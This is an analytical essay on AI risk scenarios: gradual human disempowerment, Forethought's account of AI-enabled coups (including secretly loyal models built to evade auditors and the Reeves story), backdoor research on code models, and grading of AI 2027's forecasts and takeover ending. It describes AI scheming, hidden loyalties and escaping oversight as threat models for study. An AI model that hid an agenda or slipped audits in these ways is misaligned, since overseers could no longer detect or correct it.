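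Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in decisions. In the absolute kind, they can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think even the milder outcome would be an enormous loss, though many people might accept it if asked.

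### A state that can do without taxpayers

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year in taxes, $80 billion from workers and $20 billion from company profits. If it neglects schools and hospitals until workers' tax payments fall by a tenth, it loses $8 billion. If it annoys companies until they move a tenth of their taxable profits abroad, it loses $2 billion, so its finance minister will worry more about the workers.

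AI then takes over most jobs. Revenue doubles to $200 billion, but only $10 billion now comes from workers and $190 billion comes from companies that run on AI. The same neglect of schools and hospitals now costs the government $1 billion, while the same annoyance to companies costs it $19 billion. Every citizen still has a vote, but the government has less financial reason to look after citizens and more reason to avoid regulating AI.

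Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone a basic income, would move the problem to the state. People would depend on a government that no longer depended on them, and officials could threaten to stop the payments. If AI systems also ran the police and the army, protests would be easier to put down because no human officer could refuse the order.

Losses in one domain also speed up losses in the others. The AI companies can spend part of their profits on lobbying for lower taxes and on making automation seem normal. Voters who get their news through AI systems may come to accept automation and elect politicians who loosen the rules, which raises profits again. The tobacco industry spent money for decades to influence both policy and public attitudes, while it still needed human workers and customers.

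The best real-world evidence comes from rentier states, which live mostly on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues say that these governments can become more independent of their citizens and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, which spends heavily on its citizens but doesn't let them choose their government. The Saudi case looks more like relative disempowerment. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, but most Norwegians still work and pay tax. No existing country shows what happens when a state stops needing people altogether.

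The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the paper's conclusion but doubts that taxes are so important. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he points out that the 47% of Americans whom the presidential candidate Mitt Romney dismissed for paying no income tax could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks a government takes account of people mainly because it needs them to work and because they might rebel. If he is right, people in the invented country should worry less about its tax receipts than about the year when it can replace its soldiers.

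### Would owners and voters lose control?

Readers of the paper asked how shareholders could lose their purchasing power if they still owned the companies and the law entitled them to the profits. Most shareholders already have little idea what their companies are doing, and they get paid anyway. The same readers asked why, if citizens still elected the government, no politician would win an election by pointing out that voters were starving while AI companies boomed.

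Kulveit and colleagues answer with a historical example from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. English landowners began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs, so owning the old sources of wealth may not be enough when the economy changes quickly. But the landowners didn't starve, and the people who displaced them were human, so the example suggests that power will change hands without showing that humans will lose it. Several critics thought power was more likely to end up with a few people than with no humans at all. That would also be dangerous, but it would be more like an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group deliberately seizes power.

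The economist Tyler Cowen, in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, asked when humans were ever in control. He also expected competing AIs to check one another, because he saw no reason for them to collude against people. Mowshowitz answered that the paper doesn't assume collusion. He argued that owners who let their AIs act freely will outcompete owners who insist on approving each decision, so competition is enough to take control away from owners. He added that checks and balances among humans have never done much for monkeys, so AIs checking one another might not protect people either.

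Another objection, which Christiano himself raised against Critch's story, is that AI systems that follow their users' wishes and accept correction would prevent all this. He argued that an AI chief executive that wanted what its shareholders wanted would meet the board and explain where things were heading. Critch replied that the board would already have told it to hold fewer meetings, because meetings slowed the company down. Every board would want the others to stop cutting meetings, but a board that stopped alone would put its company at a disadvantage.

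The argument then depends on how much keeping people involved slows a company's growth. If a company without human checks grows 1% a year faster than a company with them, it will be 22% larger after 20 years, and the careful company can probably survive. If it grows 10% faster, it will be nearly seven times as large. One of the paper's authors admitted in the online discussion that the paper had not directly addressed this objection, and agreed that the cost of coordination was the main question. If that cost is low, people with obedient AIs might be fine, but the paper doesn't estimate it.

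Correctable AI also helps only if somebody wants to correct it. A person who asks an AI for a comfortable life and no bad news can get both. But the AI would give a warning if even some powerful people asked whether they would lose their positions under the arrangement, and powerful people tend to ask that early. This seems a strong reason to doubt that humans would lose control completely, though it does little to protect everyone else.

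The objection most relevant to scenario writing is that the paper lacks a convincing story from start to finish. One reader asked for a story, even a caricature, in which each step was plausible and power ended up with AIs rather than with shareholders or dictators. A concrete story about a different AI danger had persuaded him that a bad outcome from it was at least possible, and he wanted a similar story for this one. An author replied that he could picture such worlds, and that he expected the denial of legal rights to AI systems to be the first safeguard to fail.

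Critch's story comes closest to what the reader wanted, but it barely explains the hardest part. The companies make fortunes, and later the farmland runs out, so at some point the shareholders must lose the income they would have spent on food. Legal rights for AI could explain this, since an AI that owned property could keep its earnings, but the story would then have to explain why voters granted those rights. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another assumption that such accounts share, which is that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence.

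### From paper to measurement

Mowshowitz had been trying to make much the same argument for some time, "with little success" by his own account, and he welcomed the paper as a version people might finally understand. A shorter form of the paper appeared as a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, where it reached researchers who don't read alignment forums.

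*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) built on the gradual disempowerment argument by turning its economic part into a flowchart, running from capable AI to widespread use, to lost jobs, to people who can't afford to survive. The flowchart makes it easier to see where a policy might interrupt this sequence, and the paper concludes that most of the effort has to come late in it, in managing how society adopts AI and in meeting people's needs. The flowchart leaves out most of the feedback between the economy, culture and the state, which was the more original part of the argument.

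*Memetic Capture* (2026) took the opposite approach and started with culture, because that is where people form their political and economic values. Its main evidence is the claim that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. That claim is far more disputed than the paper suggests, and the source cited for it dates from 2014, before most of what the paper describes.

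Researchers have begun to measure disempowerment in individual conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of "situational disempowerment" in how people actually use language models, and distinguishes this from simply deferring to the AI. It connects these patterns to the larger theory by arguing that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but their output moves away from what people value, then important work will as well. Studying conversations is a sensible intermediate step, but finding worrying ones is still far from showing that people are losing control of the economy.

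Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking disempowerment more directly, with measures such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount of money they spend unsupervised. Ordinary economic figures would be misleading. In one simple model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a few years of rising wages would not show whether the theory is right.

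The theory is therefore hard to assess so far, and it includes no dates. Critch, however, gave a 40% chance that people would cede control in this way between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. His forecast comes from a 2024 post, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, about why he had gone to work on AI for healthcare. That career change is also the clearest case of somebody acting on the idea, though he was acting on his own warning.

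### The theory came first

Several writers had described this problem before the stories appeared. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about evolution slowly eroding humanity's values, and he already called it a whimper. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander described an "ascended economy" of companies that operate without humans and gradually stop serving human values. In 2018 the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered how competition from AI could make necessities unaffordable for people. Critch credits Alexander. He also says his own earlier post argued for studying interactions among many AIs and institutions "without concrete extinction scenarios", so he had much of the theory before he wrote the story.

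Kulveit and colleagues relied even less on narrative. Their account of the state draws on research into rentier states and on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that needing people's taxes and military service made rulers more responsive to them. Their new contribution was to combine these arguments and show how a remedy in one domain could weaken another. David Krueger, a co-author, had also written with Critch in 2020 about the risks of many AI systems interacting, so the paper partly continues an older line of argument.

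The stories are more fairly credited with sharpening the idea of gradual disempowerment than with discovering it. Critch's story set out an order of events and explained why the courts wouldn't help, and his rewrites separated the force of competition from the details of any one plot. Christiano's 2021 story showed how people could blind themselves by fixing one fault at a time. He presented it as the latest in a long series of stories that had gradually improved with other people's help. He thought it plausible that such concrete thinking would change his views on alignment, but didn't say that it had.

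The stories also let critics ask what a particular chief executive does on the day her company stops benefiting anyone, which is difficult to ask about an abstract argument. That question led Critch to explain that the boards had failed to strike a bargain. A more detailed scenario for the 2025 paper could prompt similar questions and explanations if it described the year in which the shareholders stop getting paid.

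## AI-enabled coups

Unlike gradual disempowerment, an AI-enabled coup needs a plotter, who relies on AI in place of human supporters. The fullest treatment is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Forethought is a research organisation that tries to anticipate the problems a transition to superhuman AI would bring. The report is mostly argument, with a few very short stories in boxes, so we can ask whether the danger was found through argument or through writing stories.

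### Why a coup takes so many people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts were rare in mature democracies. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain military coups. Singh argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so they back whoever they expect the other soldiers to back. A tenth of an army can sometimes win if the rest wrongly believe that everyone else has accepted the new government.

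Coup plotters still need other people after they have seized power. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that was so widely unpopular that it eventually handed power back. Elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their power, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela, depend on a broad coalition of helpers. They have to offer these helpers a cause, and the helpers will refuse some orders.

AI could do the helpers' work without their scruples. Forethought is describing systems far more capable than those of 2025, which would outperform the best human experts in areas such as weapons design and political strategy and could operate robots that replace soldiers. Forethought notes that many researchers and industry leaders think such systems could plausibly exist within five or ten years. An army wouldn't have to be fully automated. By Singh's reasoning, a small loyal force might be enough if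 the rest of the army did nothing.

### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

The simplest danger is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. In one of Forethought's examples, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody settles which takes priority when they conflict. Davidson told Filan that he couldn't be confident that the US Constitution, read line by line, would forbid such an army, because its writers never imagined one.

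Better alignment research would not prevent this, because the robots would be doing exactly what their user wanted.

A secretly loyal AI would appear to serve everyone while working for one person. Forethought worries most about executives at AI companies. Once AI systems do the research that produces the next generation, an executive who controls the current systems could have them build a hidden loyalty into their successors, including any that an army later buys. Outside auditors might miss this loyalty if their own AI is weaker than the company's or the company gives them too little access.

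Some early evidence suggests that hidden behaviour of this kind is possible. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when it could see the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when it was 2024. But Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the models of 2025 weren't capable enough to maintain a secret agenda, and that thorough testing would probably expose one. It is also much easier for a model to fool a test with a known trick than to deceive suspicious examiners for years.

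Filan suggested it was reassuring that an executive who knows his AI can hide its goals from others ought to worry that it is also hiding some from him. Davidson was not convinced, because a company could train an AI to pass outsiders' tests and keep more sophisticated tests for itself. He did agree that a plotter would have to get the AI into the army faster than rival companies could, and that anyone seriously worried about misalignment would hesitate to do so. This offers no protection against plotters who don't take misalignment seriously.

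The remaining danger is that a few people get exclusive access to the most powerful AI. By April 2025, only three companies had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science benchmark. Forethought expects the field to narrow further as costs rise and as AI speeds up the leading company's research. Access could also narrow inside the company, because AI would replace the staff who now work with the best models. Suppose a company can run 100 million copies of an expert-level AI. An executive who secretly diverts 1% of them has a million expert advisers that work around the clock and don't leak to journalists. The executive's opponents could also use AI, so the danger depends on how much more capable the executive's AI is than theirs.

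Filan asked how likely such a coup was in the United States. Davidson said 10%, and called the number "very made up". He considered much of the story fairly likely, such as a handful of companies building superhuman AI. His main doubts were whether an executive would do something so egregious and whether the technology would then work. If each of those steps has a 40% chance, the chance of a coup is 16%. He then noticed that he should perhaps add the chance of a coup through a company to the chance of one through a government. If these are independent and each has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one coup is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. None of these figures should carry much weight.

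### Dr Reeves and Project Prometheus

The longest story in Forethought's report is about 200 words. In 2030 the US government merges advanced AI development into a single programme, Project Prometheus, and puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge. Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He begins to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him. No outside organisation can detect the secret loyalty. The armed forces buy the systems, and when the president moves to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

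The story shows how the three dangers can reinforce one another. Open loyalty inside the project lets Reeves create secret loyalty outside it, and his technological lead lets him keep that loyalty hidden. But the chapter describes each danger separately before ending with the story, and the report then explains the same connections in general terms. The story makes the argument easier to remember but doesn't add a new mechanism.

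The story about Reeves adds a motive. In most of the report's analysis, leaders want more power or take an opportunity when they see one. Reeves thinks he is keeping a dangerous technology away from dangerous people. In another of the short stories, officers plot because they are convinced that the civilian government will ruin national security. Plotters who believe they are preventing something worse are common in real coups, but the analysis barely covers them.

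The Reeves story is too short to be much of a test of year-by-year writing. It has one date and skips the points at which somebody might have stopped Reeves. A writer who had to fill in 2031 would need to say why the army bought everything from one supplier and what the dismissed researchers told Congress.

Davidson raised several such difficulties when Filan questioned him. An army would use hundreds of different AI systems combined in complicated ways, so he found it hard to say whether one company's model could gain control of them all. Military contractors would check the designs. Someone testing a stored copy of a disloyal model could also discover the plot five years later, once testing methods had improved. He called the idea of robots replacing soldiers one for one a simplification. A longer scenario would probably have revealed these obstacles, which might have made the danger look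 smaller.

### An idea made by substitution

When Davidson announced the report online, he compared it with the standard account of AI takeover, in which people build superhuman AI, the AI is misaligned, and it seizes power for itself. In his version, a small group controls the AI, and it seizes power for them. Anyone who knew the standard account could have made this one substantive change without writing a story.

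Davidson used the same method for secret loyalties in his interview with 80,000 Hours. Safety researchers already worried about "scheming", in which an AI develops an agenda that nobody intended and hides it during testing. He argued that a secret loyalty must be technically easier, because people would be working hard to create and hide it. If accidental scheming is possible at all, deliberate scheming on someone's behalf should be possible sooner.

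Davidson (2025) drew the parallel three months before the Reeves story, in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he called a rough note. He leaned towards thinking a human takeover would be worse, because developers train AI systems to be kind, while people who seize power are more likely than average to be cruel or vengeful. He also gave the main counterargument, that if an AI seizes power, its training has at least partly failed.

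Davidson doesn't tell Filan how he first came to the idea. The closest he gets is describing Forethought's agenda, which lists coups among the big issues for the coming decades, alongside rights for AI systems and the division of resources in space. This suggests that somebody asked what else could go wrong in a transition to superhuman AI and went through the possibilities. The evidence that the idea came from analogy is good but circumstantial, since people may not publish ideas in the order they had them.

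Analogy with the takeover argument can't explain the whole report. The part on open loyalty has no obvious counterpart in that argument, because a misaligned AI, unlike a president, has no lawful claim to an army. This part seems to draw more on political science, including research on coups and on leaders who weaken democracy from within.

### How neglected was it?

Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups second in importance, after AI takeover. He told Filan that anyone deciding where to put extra effort should put coups first, because so few people were working on them. The online announcement called the risk "much more neglected" than AI takeover.

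The worry was not new. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". That same year, Allan Dafoe wrote a research agenda for AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Forethought hopes to succeed. He warned that power could shift from the public to leaders and leave democracies open to capture, and he named autonomous weapons as one cause. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, offered up to $4 million for projects against AI-driven concentration of power.

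In an online comment on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, someone who had worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk recalled that human takeover was a common topic there, and that several people had concluded it would probably be better than an AI takeover. If that is right, some of the neglect was a deliberate choice about priorities.

Davidson has a stronger case that specific work was neglected. He knew of very few people developing ways to detect a loyalty that a skilled insider had planted in a model and was trying to hide, compared with the many who study accidental misalignment. Security teams at AI companies had concentrated on preventing theft of their models, whereas a plotter would aim to alter them. The report made a known danger more specific, mainly by separating the ways it could arise and setting out who would have to do what about each. The Reeves story contributed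 little to this. Kokotajlo and Lifland both commented on the report, and their own *AI 2027*, published the same month, also has a small group's control of AI in its plot, so the two works are not independent discoveries.

Critics doubted that the problem deserved the effort, even if it was neglected. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. If a human dictator also prevented an AI takeover that otherwise had a 30% chance of happening, his coup would avert an expected loss of 30% while destroying only 10%, so stopping him would be a mistake under these assumptions.

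The sum treats the two risks as unrelated, but they are probably linked. A plotter has to trust his AI with an army. If the AI takes power and then hands it to him, alignment was evidently working quite well, so the AI takeover he supposedly prevented would have been much less likely than 30%. If alignment wasn't working, his coup may be the first stage of an AI takeover. Davidson also rejects the assumption that a human takeover would be much milder than an AI takeover. The objection is still a good reason to check how each safeguard affects both risks.

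### What would stop Dr Reeves

Forethought's main proposals match the three dangers fairly closely. It recommends rules about how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and enough independent people with the power to notice and object.

| Danger | Proposed safeguards | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Train AI to obey the law; divide command of military AI among several people | Laws are often ambiguous, and leaders want prompt obedience |
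| Secret loyalty | Give independent auditors access to the model and its training data; apply security rules to senior executives; buy military AI from several suppliers | Auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking |
| Exclusive access | Disclose what the best systems can do; share them with several independent bodies | Sharing dangerous abilities may also help terrorists or hostile states |

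A leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to power. Forethought replies that some, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government, can't be changed unless both sides agree. It also expects many would-be plotters to be opportunists who might use a way to seize power if they happened to have one but would never go looking for it, so even a removable safeguard could stop them.

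Filan raised a deeper problem with training AI to follow the law. The United States exists because some British subjects broke the law, and an incorruptible robot army would presumably have stopped them. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much. He said an automated army would act in some way in a constitutional crisis, whether or not anybody had thought about whom it should support. He suggested having the AI predict what the Supreme Court would decide if its judges were acting in good faith, which would help in an ordinary dispute but not in a justified rebellion.

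Preventing AI-enabled coups can also conflict with other safety aims. Some people want a single national AI project because it would end the race between companies and make theft harder. But it would also leave the country with no second developer able to check the first one's work. Davidson thinks a very carefully designed single project could still be safer than the weak controls of 2025, but he would prefer several regulated projects that audit one another's models.

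### Company rules and Claude Mythos

In April 2025 Forethought observed that the rules governing AI behaviour weren't designed with coups in mind. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that instructs it to refuse to help anyone seize illegitimate power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's reasoning is that such seizures have traditionally needed many people's cooperation, so Claude should think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse as a soldier might.

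This doesn't prove that the report was responsible, but Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution, is among those Forethought thanks for comments. The rule is also limited, because Anthropic can rewrite it and because it applies to the company's general-purpose models, whereas the report's worst cases involve specialised military ones.

Funders' interest is harder to attribute to the report because some of it came earlier. Davidson and Finnveden did most of the research while working at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, and the Future of Life Institute's grants were already a year old when the report came out. After publication, the argument spread largely through long interviews, including the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025). These brought the idea to people who could work on it, though reaching them did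 not amount to a research programme.

A partial test came in spring 2026, when Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos, was too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems before others had similar tools.

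Forethought had predicted that companies would probably keep advanced hacking abilities from the public, and had recommended giving them first to the defenders of critical systems. Both things happened within about a year. In the debate that followed, some argued that Mythos made a coup more plausible by reducing the number of skilled people a group would need to disrupt a state at a critical moment. Others were concerned that a private company had decided, by its own criteria, whose systems were important enough to protect and who could be trusted with the model. This second concern seems better supported by what happened. Nobody accused Anthropic of plotting anything, and several organisations had access, so its position was far from Reeves's. But there was no agreed procedure for making the decision, and a less scrupulous company would have had the same freedom.

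### When fear of a coup becomes a reason for one

A leader who takes the report seriously may conclude that someone will control superhuman AI and that this person should be a friend. He could install allies to supervise the AI companies, remove people he distrusts, and speed up the race with foreign rivals, all in the name of preventing a coup. During the Cold War, both superpowers supported dictators of doubtful loyalty for similar reasons.

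The standard reply is that trying to seize power is a bad bet, because very few people can end up in control and an ally who helps a leader today may replace him tomorrow. Forethought adds that as long as people don't know who will be able to seize power, they all have an interest in making it impossible. This is a good argument for acting early, but it weakens as the leading company and its political allies become easier to identify, because they will then know that they are the ones who could seize power.

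Reeves would never have found it persuasive, because he believed that if he didn't control the technology, the Pentagon would. Someone like him needs evidence that nobody else can misuse it either, and only visible, mutual safeguards could provide that. Davidson now thinks the word "coup" can be an obstacle, because it sounds like an accusation against particular people. In many settings he prefers "system integrity", meaning that an AI does what its makers claim and nobody has tampered with it. A government could require this of every supplier without first deciding whom it suspects.

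## AI 2027 and its forecasts

Kokotajlo never finished the sequel to his 2021 story, but after leaving OpenAI in 2024 he founded the AI Futures Project to produce a new scenario. *AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025. It gives many dates and numbers, and the team has graded them publicly, so readers can judge fairly precisely how accurate the forecast has been so far. The grades do not show whether the scenario drew attention to a neglected danger.

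### How the team made it

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of AI 2027. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme, Larsen had founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Dean specialised in AI chips. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

The early part of the story extends existing trends, such as growth in the number of arithmetic operations used to train leading models. According to *AI 2027*, training GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 operations and GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25, and the fictional Agent-1 of late 2025 takes 4 × 10^27. That is a 67-fold rise followed by a 200-fold rise over a similar period, so the team expected growth to accelerate.

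Trends are less useful for forecasting once AI does the research and governments start to react. The team's tabletop exercise starts at April 2027 in the scenario because the team thinks this is the last point that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". Later events are dated just as exactly but rest much more on judgement and on what players did in the exercises.

The reviewers included Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of current AI methods, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of those methods. Many others came from the authors' circle, including Shlegeris, Carlsmith and two of the three people who wrote Forethought's report. To attract outside criticism, the team offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed the story, and $2,500 for a good rival scenario.

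### The plot

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company. In 2025 it sells AI agents that impress people but often bungle their tasks, while it concentrates on models that can speed up AI research. AI takes over much of its coding in early 2026, and later that year China's government combines the country's AI projects to catch up. By April 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than the best humans, and China has stolen a copy. The US government starts treating the company rather like a defence contractor. OpenBrain then uses a model called Agent-4 to do research 50 times faster, without knowing whether Agent-4 is aligned, and its Chinese rival is only two months behind. The story has two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain continues, and misaligned AI takes over and wipes out humanity. In the slowdown ending, the American superintelligence obeys a committee of company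 leaders and government officials, who use their power fairly well. China's superintelligence is misaligned but weaker, so the United States gives it resources in deep space in return for its cooperation.

### What the team claimed

Kokotajlo and his colleagues called the story their best guess but the task impossible, comparing it to predicting the course of a third world war. They hoped it would make very fast progress seem plausible, or at least get sceptics to explain exactly where they disagreed. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been the single likeliest year (the mode) in their forecasts for superhuman AI and that their medians were later, so they had not claimed it would probably arrive in 2027.

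A forecaster's most likely year can be earlier than their median year. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster gives an 80% chance to other years, and the median is 2029.

Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Astral Codex Ten says they kept the old date partly because it would have been annoying to change, and suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there is about a 20% chance that events move at least that fast. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had played the wargame and reviewed the website, nevertheless described it in his post on *AI 2027* as an attempt at a baseline or median. Kokotajlo added to the confusion when he told a columnist, in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts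 storms ahead* (2025), that his team predicted AIs "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post to correct misunderstandings about its timelines, most of them probably caused by the scenario's title.

### What "65% of the pace" means

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published their first grading of AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that the quantities they had predicted were changing at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update gives 70–90%, depending on which measures one includes and how one combines them.

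These percentages measure how fast events are moving compared with the scenario, so 65% does not mean that 65% of the predictions came true. If a company's revenue rises by $10 billion in six months in the scenario but takes eight months to do so in reality, the pace is 6/8, or 75%, even though the prediction eventually comes true.

The same division gives new dates for the scenario's milestones at a different pace. In AI 2027, full coding automation starts an intelligence explosion around January 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence arrives about a year later, at 33 months. At 65% of that pace, the milestones would come after 21/0.65, or 32 months, and 33/0.65, or 51 months. The table shows the results for several speeds.

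| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the story) | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

The bottom row matches the range in the February review, late 2027 to mid-2029. But the calculation assumes that progress stays at a constant fraction of the story's speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so they moved their range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

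### What went into the grade

Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to get the 65%, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power and they didn't want one topic to count for so much. This is a sensible choice, but it lowers the headline figure. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The individual predictions varied in accuracy. The team expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Other forecasters also overestimated progress in a survey, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the actual score was 81%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than that of the leading company in the scenario. The predicted jump in the size of training runs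 probably didn't happen. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that nobody had trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025, but they were very unsure because companies disclose so little.

An error by the AI Futures Project affected its result for "time horizon", a measure used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Progress was at 66% of the expected pace when compared with the curve the group originally displayed, but the group had drawn that curve incorrectly. Against a typical curve that its model actually produced, the figure was 104%.

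The starting estimate was also a problem. In the story, AI makes OpenBrain's software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. After publication, METR reported an experiment in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project therefore lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 was then about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Because there had been progress in between, the group considers the poor grade arguably too harsh.

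The August update dropped the old benchmark and computing predictions, which may explain some of the improvement on the February figure. The worst result was for public interest in AI. The group wonders whether it chose the wrong survey, because AI plainly seems more prominent than it was a year earlier. That may be right, but forecasters will rarely score badly if they can replace a measure after seeing the result.

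The main plot error in AI 2027 was in the section "China Wakes Up". By August 2026 the group saw no sign that Beijing had merged its AI companies or made acquiring computing power a national priority. AI 2027 was about right that Chinese models would trail by around six months. It also had one American company three to nine months ahead of the others, but by early 2026 the actual gap was zero to two months. That error matters more than a benchmark being reached later than predicted, because in the scenario a single company with a clear lead decides what to do about Agent-4.

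### Two readings from November 2026

Later evidence is mixed on whether AI progress is ahead of the scenario or behind it. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says this puts real progress several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) The comparison is loose because the scenario's figure of 1.9 is for how much AI speeds up software research, while METR's is for how fast capabilities improve. At the bottom of METR's range, Anthropic would be behind the scenario.

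The report changed some forecasts. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #194*, Kokotajlo's baseline is now an intelligence explosion in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks some people are overreacting.

The writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data to reach almost the opposite conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he reports that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than the scenario implied. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Naam uses little or nothing from Anthropic, which had not released equally detailed data, so he and METR may both be right about the companies they studied.

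### Disputes about the dates

Even the AI Futures Project now sees "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons alone. Nobody knows what length of task an AI must be able to handle before a company could do without human programmers, and people disagree about how quickly the horizon's doublings will speed up. Suppose, for illustration, that the horizon is one hour, the next doubling takes six months, and full automation needs a horizon of about 2,000 hours, or 11 doublings. If every doubling takes six months, full automation arrives in 66 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it arrives in 41 months, and if each takes 20% less, in 27 months. Measurements are too noisy for a few early doublings to show which of these is right.

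Lifland distrusted the scenario's model from the start because he felt it must contain mistakes he hadn't found. Its forecast for a superhuman coder was December 2028, while his own median was 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

The group has since added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates a speedup of 2 times today and thinks full automation corresponds to about 20 times. He assumes that the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so full automation would arrive around May 2028. Starting from his rough lower bound for today's speedup, 1.04, it would take about 44 months. The group's full model, unlike this calculation, lets the doublings get faster. Kokotajlo finds it encouraging that this method, a revenue method and the old one give similar dates. But the same three people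 chose the inputs to all three methods, and they concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the original timelines, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures Project's own forecasters expected. Six months after publication, it quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who was asked what was holding agents back and answered, "Actually making it work." On this view, AI develops like an ordinary technology, with impressive demonstrations early on and reliability years later. Alexander joked that Kokotajlo answered all of the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's questions about such bottlenecks by saying that his model already included them. The scenario needs AI to work well only inside one company at first, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't refute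 it. But a model can include a bottleneck and still underestimate it, and FutureSearch disagreed about how long the delay would be.

### Could the story encourage a race?

Readers could take *AI 2027* as a recommendation, though the team says it isn't one. In the hopeful ending, the United States can strike a good bargain with China's AI because the United States has more computing power. An official might conclude from this that the United States must stay ahead no matter what. It would be hard to tell whether the story had this effect, since companies and governments were already competing before it appeared.

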